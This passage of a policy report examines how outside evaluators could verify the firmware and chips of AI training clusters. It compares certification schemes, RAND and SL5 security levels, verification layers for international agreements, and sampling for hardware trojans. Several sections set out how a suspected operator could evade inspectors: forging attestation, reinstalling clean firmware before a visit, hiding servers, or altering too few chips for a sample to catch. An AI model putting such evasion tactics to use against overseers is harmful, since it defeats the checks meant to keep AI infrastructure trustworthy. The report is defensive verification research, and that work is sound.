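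Both schemes have missed serious flaws in the functions they examine most closely. In 2017 researchers showed that a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak encryption keys, although chips containing it had passed Common Criteria and an earlier version of FIPS 140. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described another Infineon flaw, which went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

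The telecoms industry has its own scheme, NESAS, run by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Auditors examine how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory then tests a particular release against the industry's specifications for that type of equipment. The audit is normally valid for two years. The laboratory mostly tests the product from outside, for example by scanning it for known flaws and sending it malformed messages, and does not review its source code. NESAS has no specifications for AI servers or accelerators, so an evaluator could not use it to certify a cluster, though they could copy its structure.

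### Certificates for organisations

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the certificates that a cloud provider is most likely to show its customers. Neither examines a product.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines an organisation's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically between three months and a year. The report has no formal expiry date, but customers usually expect a new one every year.

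ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies an organisation for three years and returns each year for a smaller audit. The organisation decides which sites and activities the certificate covers, so a customer has to check that it includes the relevant data centre.

An auditor under either scheme might confirm that an operator has a process for patching firmware, and might look at records from a few machines. These checks would provide useful evidence about the operator's habits. But an operator could follow its process perfectly and still install vendor firmware that contains a backdoor, because neither scheme requires anyone to read the firmware.

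### How a SAFE review works

The scheme closest to an evaluator's needs is SAFE, which reviews the firmware of data-centre devices. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft explained in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) that cloud providers had been hiring their own reviewers and keeping the results to themselves. Microsoft and Google therefore worked with the Open Compute Project to create a review whose results everyone could use.

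Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on what to examine. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model (a description of who might attack the device and how), or writes one if none exists. The reviewer then reads the source code, including the code fixed permanently in the chip, and looks for hard-coded passwords, memory errors, leftover debugging functions and outdated libraries with known flaws. These are much like the faults HCSEC found in Huawei's products.

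This is Scope 1. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of a device that should not fully trust one another, and Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe reviews by their company, NCC Group, at each level. In one device, the reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which could have let an attacker use one to exploit the other. In another, they quickly showed that a physical attack on the firmware checks was plausible. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, recommends also examining the chip's design code for the most sensitive blocks, such as the root of trust.

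After the vendor has fixed the flaws and the reviewer has checked the fixes, the reviewer writes two reports. The detailed one goes to the vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The short public one summarises the scope, lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores, and identifies the exact firmware by its hash. The reviewer signs it digitally.

The hash makes the short report much more useful than an ordinary certificate, because an evaluator can compare the hash with the measurement that a device reports through attestation. Kelly's argument that this combination removes the need to trust a single entity is too strong for firmware whose source is secret. The framework does not list rebuilding the firmware among the reviewer's tasks, so there may be only the vendor's word that the binary the reviewer hashed was built from the code it read. HCSEC's experience suggests that this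 needs checking even when the vendor means well.

### Who controls the result

A technical committee at the Open Compute Project judges prospective reviewers mainly on sample reports, which should describe the vulnerabilities found and explain why others probably do not exist. New reviewers get a probationary year, and later approvals last one to three years. The committee can remove a reviewer that loses its signing key or endorses firmware with hard-coded passwords. A vendor must not control the company that audits it.

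But the vendor still picks the reviewer and can pick a different one next time. The buyers and reviewers also had a large part in writing the rules. Gunter Ollmann of IOActive, who contributed to the framework's first draft, praised the "accredited and mutually trusted pool" of auditors in the Open Compute Project's launch announcement. His own company was in that pool. Such involvement is normal for an industry standard, and cloud providers have good reason to want their suppliers examined properly, but it would matter more to a regulator that suspected a cluster's operator, such as Microsoft or Google.

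The vendor's control over publication is a bigger weakness. Kondziela and colleagues write that nothing from a review becomes public unless the vendor asks for it. The framework also lets a vendor leave out findings that need a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days, or hold back the whole report. A short report that lists no open flaws could therefore omit some that the vendor and reviewer know about. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withholds too much information, but outsiders would see only that no report had appeared.

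SAFE also has no pass mark. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, a device becomes an "approved product" once the reviewer submits its report, which may list unrepaired flaws. Vendors often overstate what this approval means. ELE Times' *Nuvoton’s NPCM8mnx BMC Chip Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Certification* says the chip meets the "highest standards of hardware and firmware security", which SAFE reviews are not designed to establish.

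A companion document, S.O.L.I.D., has partly filled this gap since January 2026 by listing properties that each type of device should have. For example, accelerators need a root of trust, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and measurements that an outside verifier can request, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes the reviewer Keysight. If a device lacks one of these, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway. A SAFE report can now list which requirements a device meets, but the reviewer still judges how much a missing one matters.

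### Ten products and one accelerator

Vendors, reviewers and news outlets have named at least ten products with SAFE reviews, from six companies and the open Caliptra project. There may be more, because a vendor can publish a report without announcing it.

Three are solid-state drives. SK hynix published a short report on its PE9010 drive in 2023. IOActive describes it as a report on threat modelling, so the work may not have included a full code review. That might explain why *SK hynix achieves first OCP S.A.F.E. recognition for SSD solution* (2025) is about a later drive, the PEB110, which Keysight reviewed. Virtium has announced the third, a server boot drive.

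Another four are for starting or managing servers. AMI (2025) published reports on the open-source Community Editions of its Aptio boot firmware and MegaRAC BMC firmware. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announced compliance for a newer BMC release. Nuvoton's product is a BMC chip.

AMI's first BMC report is from December 2024, three months before the company disclosed its login flaw. The flaw was in SPx, a different line of AMI's BMC firmware from the one reviewed. But a buyer who knew only that AMI's BMC firmware was "S.A.F.E. approved" could easily have thought the review covered the buyer's own servers. AMI adds to the confusion by advertising "verified development services", although a SAFE endorsement applies to only one firmware version on one product. A server maker that adapts the reviewed code for its own boards produces a new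 binary with a different hash, which needs another review.

Two of the products are roots of trust, and their public results are the most informative. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, which the project's developers addressed before publication. PUFrt, from PUFsecurity, is a design block that generates and stores secrets inside other companies' chips. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* reported in October 2026 that a Scope 3 review found two weaknesses against physical attack, each rated 1.0 out of 10 for severity. ASPEED, which makes BMC chips, has built PUFrt into some of its products, according to Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP*. The approval does not cover ASPEED's chips.

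AMD's MI300X is the only accelerator among the ten products with public SAFE reviews. In 2023 Kelly wrote that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short audit of it. AMD has since released newer accelerators, and any firmware update to the MI300X would have needed another review. None of the ten products comes from NVIDIA or from the makers of the drives in its DGX B200 server. So no public SAFE review appears to cover a current AI accelerator, and an evaluator of a typical NVIDIA cluster would find few reports it could use.

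SAFE requires a review of every production version of a device's firmware, though the reviewer can focus on the changes. Each result therefore applies until the next release, which suits firmware better than a five-year certificate does. A result can still go out of date while the firmware stays the same, because new flaws may be found in it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reported a flaw in EDK II, the public boot-firmware code, and warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. It is unclear whether any SAFE-reviewed firmware contained the flaw. But SAFE relies almost entirely on experts reading code, and experts missed this flaw for 18 years, until Anthropic found it with the help of an unreleased AI model.

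### Certify the product or assess the vendor?

The NCSC has moved away from product certificates. The UK stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, though it still recognises those from other countries. In published criticism, the NCSC says such schemes check one version of a product against fixed requirements at one moment, which gives little confidence about later versions or how the vendor will respond to new threats.

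In 2022 guidance for telecoms operators, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended assessing how a vendor works. The vendor publishes a declaration of its security practices. The operator then checks those practices on releases of its choosing, tests the equipment, and considers how the vendor has handled earlier flaws. The NCSC's 2018 searches for OpenSSL in Huawei's software were an early check of this kind.

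Huawei's certificates support the NCSC's argument. In 2020 the company's 5G base station passed NESAS and received a Common Criteria certificate at a level that includes source code review. The next year the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software engineering. Both results could be correct, since the laboratories and HCSEC examined different things and possibly different versions. But a buyer who relied on the certificates would not have learned what HCSEC had found about Huawei's software engineering.

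Supporters of certification also have a good case. The GSMA argues that a shared scheme saves vendors from meeting different requirements in every country. Small operators benefit too, because they lack the staff to assess a large vendor and the bargaining power to make it cooperate. Ofcom found trouble with equipment testing at some British telecoms companies, which suggests that this problem is real. The European Union has chosen to keep and improve certification. Its version of Common Criteria, in use since February 2025, requires vendors to watch for new vulnerabilities and allows authorities to withdraw a certificate.

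The two sides also differ less than they seem to, because NESAS and the higher levels of Common Criteria examine a vendor's development process as well as its product. For a training cluster, the NCSC's approach is probably the better guide to the firmware a vendor will release next year. But it cannot identify what is on a machine today. To do that, an evaluator needs a result tied to a particular binary, as in SAFE.

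| Scheme | Device is genuine | Silicon matches the design | Device runs released firmware | No serious weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | May cover delivery procedures, but not each device | Not checked on delivered chips | Identifies the certified version, but not what is installed | Partly, for the claimed protections in one version |
| FIPS 140-3 | Not covered | Not covered | Identifies the validated module, but not what is installed | Partly, for cryptographic functions only |
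| NESAS (telecoms only) | Not covered | Not covered | Identifies the tested release, but not what is installed | Partly, through outside tests and a process audit |
| SOC 2 | May cover purchasing controls | Not covered | May cover controls on updates | No product review |
| ISO 27001 | May cover supplier management | Not covered | May cover management of updates | No product review |
| OCP SAFE | Can review how a device proves its identity, but not each device | Can review the design, but not the finished chip | Supplies a hash to compare with attestation | Partly, through code review of one release |

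## Assessing a data centre that trains frontier models

No existing certificate covers a whole training cluster, so an evaluator at a real site would first need a standard to assess it against. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers that a company should be able to stop at each level. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for the report, which focuses on frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time.

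| Level | Attackers | Hardware and firmware | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust | Yearly review by the company's own staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Review of suppliers' security; security updates within 21 days | Accredited outside firm reviews the system and tries to break in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reputable hardware suppliers; critical updates within 7 days | Elite outside team gets the design, the code and an employee's login |
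| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Source-code audit of all hardware | Outside team has experience against foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key components; hardware made in-house or from highly trusted makers | As for SL4; government accreditation not necessary |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL4 audit is the closest to HCSEC's work on Huawei's source code. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs and network cards were a particularly large gap, and the lack of public SAFE reviews for current accelerators suggests they still are.

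The update deadlines, which also apply to firmware, would be a problem for evaluators. From SL3 upwards, they would have only seven days to review a critical security update before the company had to install it on its production systems.

RAND's levels are meant to prevent the theft of weights rather than protect a model's integrity, so a company could meet them and still have a chip that silently corrupts training. Many of the measures would help with both problems, but a certificate of integrity would require more. RAND also wrote that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An SL4 certificate would therefore show that a site had followed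 a respected list, but experts would disagree about how much protection that gave.

### Requirements that take years to meet

RAND judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force has since been working on it with AI companies, chip suppliers and government specialists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5.

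The group published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Unlike RAND's levels, it covers integrity as well as theft. It deals only with measures that companies must plan years ahead to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

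Accelerators are the clearest example. The draft requires them to have a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links to other accelerators, protection against physical tampering, and memory that the host machine can't read. A designer has to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a buyer has to negotiate for them while the chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

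Buildings also need early planning. The draft standard adapts the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive secrets, including shielding against radio emissions. IAPS makes the general point that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. It found that US data centre operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, so companies may finish many sites before the standard is ready.

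Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a company would test a sample to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation gives valid results, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A small sample can expose a design fault, because every chip of that model would have it. But these checks wouldn't find a hardware trojan. For that, the draft relies on chip makers' own safeguards and on physical inspection, such as X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. The draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which helps against an intruder but not against the manufacturer.

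For an outside evaluator, the weakest part of the draft is the final approval, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. The task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It may help a company that wants to protect itself, but a regulator that distrusts the company could not rely on it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since described a type of SL5 site that RAND thinks companies can build with today's technology. These sites only run finished models (inference), with fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted physical access. Fixed software would help an evaluator because an assessment would stay valid for longer. A training cluster can't easily operate under the same limits, since its engineers keep changing the code and replacing parts.

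The US government is also developing a standard. America's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *Securing AI Data Center*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Comments on the draft by Guo and Tomlinson closed on 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the draft is voluntary for companies but may later become part of government contracts. The draft leaves the supply chain, the building and the staff to a related initiative, so an evaluator would still lack official guidance on much of a site.

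### Starting with the management network

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the design of a training cluster and concluded that none was written with training in mind. Security equipment in an ordinary data centre mainly inspects traffic entering and leaving the building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators. That traffic may be too heavy for ordinary monitoring tools, and the accelerators' network has no points where they could inspect it.

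The management network is more practical to inspect. The foundation recommends giving it the highest level of protection, isolating it, restricting access to the BMCs and vetting the companies that supply firmware. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, adds that a thief could copy a model's weights out through this network, so checking it helps against theft as well as sabotage.

Other advice puts less emphasis on AI-specific risks. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners see most AI hardware risks as similar to those of conventional computers, although accelerators add drivers and firmware that an attacker could target. Both views seem right, since BMCs were a problem long before AI clusters. An evaluator experienced with ordinary servers would know how to begin assessing the management network, but would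 have much less experience to draw on for the links between accelerators.

### Proposals for checking a rival state

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have thought hardest about sites whose operators may cheat. They mainly want to verify how a country uses its chips, but some of their methods would also help someone evaluating hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how to locate AI chips and show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. In their simplest proposal, inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to allow access. They also think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies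 make the chips and developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

A count would supply the independent inventory that attestation lacks, but it would show only that the chips are present.

A power meter could help check an operator's server count. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 servers and hides another 1,000 in the same building. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the hidden ones use 10 megawatts, and the meter reads 10% more than the declared servers need. Ten hidden servers would add only 0.1%, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

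Using power to work out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult against a state that is trying to deceive the inspectors, though access to some of the code would help. They prefer an accounting method in which the operator declares every job and inspectors verify as many as they can, for example by re-running parts of them on computers that both sides trust. The remaining capacity is

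unverified chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours.

The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In a hypothetical site, 100,000 H100 GPUs running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 10.8 million remain. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so verifying 95% of the chip-hours would not rule out a training run of that size.

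Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the more technical methods are years away. But they think limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips would need only small changes to existing technology. They also estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor, to monitor an existing chip, in less than two years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six types of check, called layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own.

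| Layer | How it works | Advantages, in the authors' view | Disadvantages, in the authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Clearest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Technical, logistical and security problems; best versions need new hardware around the chip |
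| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total computing with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Simple, with precedents; ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
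| National intelligence | Each state collects its own evidence | Has precedents; a state may not need cooperation | Adversarial; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around the first three layers until research advances substantially. One open problem for the chip layer is how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design code.

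Network taps and power meters are particularly useful when the evaluator distrusts the chips, because altered firmware can't directly falsify a reading from a separate device. But the layers are less independent of the operator, which owns the building, the power supply and the cables, and employs the people inspectors would interview. A government that took part in a violation could also threaten whistleblowers.

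### When the operator is the suspect

RAND and the SL5 Task Force mainly describe how a company can protect itself, so the company controls the safeguards. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort from someone who has it. One of RAND's SL4 measures bars third parties from ever accessing the protected machines. These rules are sensible precautions against spies, but a dishonest operator could use them to control what an evaluator sees.

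The evaluator would need its own source for nearly everything it would normally ask the operator to supply.

| Task | With a trusted operator | With a suspected operator |
|---|---|---|
| List the equipment | Use the operator's records | Compare vendors' delivery records, a physical count and power readings |
| Choose what to test | Agree on convenient machines | Draw serial numbers at random after the operator has committed to a list |
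| Check firmware | Collect attestation reports | Collect reports, but allow for forgery |
| Examine the management network | Study the operator's diagrams and logs | Trace the cables and record the traffic independently |
| Watch for later changes | Ask the operator to report them | Use cameras, seals and surprise visits |

Unannounced inspections matter more for firmware than for hardware. With a day's notice, an operator could hardly replace thousands of servers, but it might reinstall genuine firmware on all of them over the management network. Unannounced attestation requests would help, as long as the operator can't forge the reports.

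Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. This is probably right for counting chips and tracing cables, but less so for checking what is inside the chips, because an inspector can't tell from standing beside a rack whether its accelerators contain a trojan.

### How many accelerators to test

An evaluator can't examine every chip closely, so it would have to test a random sample. As a hypothetical example, suppose a site has *N* = 100,000 accelerators, of which *D* are altered, and the evaluator tests *n* of them using a test that never misses an altered chip.

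If 1% of the chips are altered, each test has a 99% chance of picking a good one. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of a site's accelerators were altered, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This chance depends very little on the size of the site, so about 300 tests would also be enough for a million accelerators.

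The task becomes much harder when only a few chips are altered. Each altered chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ.

If 10 chips are altered, the evaluator has to test about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing 300 would give a 3% chance.

| Altered chips | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Tests needed if the test misses half of altered chips |
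|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 | About 52,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | Impossible |

Ten altered chips could still do harm, because training repeatedly combines results from all the accelerators and errors from a few can spread to the whole model. An attacker who knew that an evaluator would test 300 chips would therefore have good reason to alter very few. Altering the foundry's masks would put the trojan in every chip made from them, so a single reliable test of any of those chips would find it.

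No available test is close to perfect, though, and the most direct one, imaging, destroys the chip. If an accelerator costs $30,000, imaging 300 would destroy $9 million worth, which a large operator could afford. Imaging 26,000 would destroy more than a quarter of the cluster, worth $780 million. Time is an even bigger obstacle, because one microscope would need three and a half years per H100, or about 1,000 years for 300. An evaluator might image a handful of chips and use quicker, weaker tests on a larger sample.

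The SL5 draft does not give a sample size. Whatever size an evaluator chose, the result would cover fewer of the site's accelerators as the operator replaced them.

### What outsiders had examined by December 2026

Most public information about the security of training clusters comes from the companies that run them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on the data that can leave its systems. It also said these measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows interest in the standard but doesn't establish that either company meets it.

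Companies can also leave out bad news when disclosure is voluntary. IAPS points out that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

Government testers have had access to models and products rather than to training hardware. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them. The findings provide no evidence about the firmware or chips OpenAI uses to train its models.

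AI companies also hold certificates such as SOC 2 and hire private firms to attack their systems. The detailed results usually stay confidential. No public report appears to describe an outsider's examination of the firmware and silicon of a cluster that trains frontier models.

The nearest precedent is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for inference rather than training. When introducing it in 2024, Apple promised to publish the software for every production server, including boot firmware, so that researchers could inspect it. Apple also said that it photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and that an observer from outside the company monitors its checks. Researchers can test the software claim by studying what Apple publishes, but for the hardware checks the public has only Apple's description and no detailed report by the observer. Apple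 designs both the chips and the servers, so it can open more of the system to inspection than a company that buys accelerators from NVIDIA.

The law gives outsiders some rights, but none clearly lets them audit a training cluster's hardware. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement, and it can demand documents, appoint independent experts and seek access to a model, including its source code. These powers were written for evaluating models, and it is unclear how far they would let an expert inspect a server or its baseboard management controller (BMC).

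Europe's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lets national authorities inspect the sites of important cloud and data centre providers and order independent security audits. However, its definition of a data centre service excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre might therefore avoid rules that would apply to a provider renting out the same machines.

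American law relies more on disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside assessors. Legislators removed a provision from the bill that would have required independent audits from 2030. At the federal level, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 calls for a security framework for AI that the military buys. Eclypsium, which has a commercial interest in a broad reading, says the section covers the underlying hardware and firmware, counterfeit parts and tampering. The section applies to military purchases and gives no one a general right to inspect commercial clusters.

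AI testing in Britain is voluntary. The country's network security regulations allow regulators to inspect essential services, and in November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend these regulations to large data centres. As with the European directive, these powers concern the security of the service. They do not set a method for checking accelerators.

### Cost, secrecy and the risk from inspectors

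Operators will object to the cost, especially if an inspection stops a training run. If an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, shutting down 100,000 of them for a day costs $4.8 million. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions even when an operator is responding to an attack. But an evaluator could do much of its work before the operator accepts the machines, or during planned maintenance. It could also image accelerators that have already failed, since destroying them would cost the operator little, although they wouldn't be a random sample and their maker may want them back under warranty.

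Protecting secrets is a harder problem, because a visit could reveal a model's weights, its training methods, the layout of the cluster or a vendor's designs. Inspecting a new site before the operator loads any models would protect the weights and training methods, but it would not detect later changes. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to large clusters and analysing the data without giving inspectors direct access to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a practical precedent. It lets a country cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during an inspection, while inspectors choose some of the rooms at random. These rules are less suitable when inspectors need to examine the computers themselves, and no country requested a surprise inspection of this kind in the convention's first 25 years.

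Inspectors can also make a site less secure. One of them might be a spy, and an attacker who stole their list of unrepaired flaws could exploit it. Network taps are especially risky because they sit where the most sensitive data passes. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet these devices thoroughly, and that several parties approve any action that could disable a country's chips.

Nuclear disarmament researchers have proposed that the host supply several identical copies of each instrument the inspectors need. The inspectors choose one at random to use on site and take another away to examine. The used instrument never leaves, so it cannot carry secrets out. This would work for a power meter or a camera, but it would be harder for a modern network tap because both sides would first have to check the tap's own chips and firmware.
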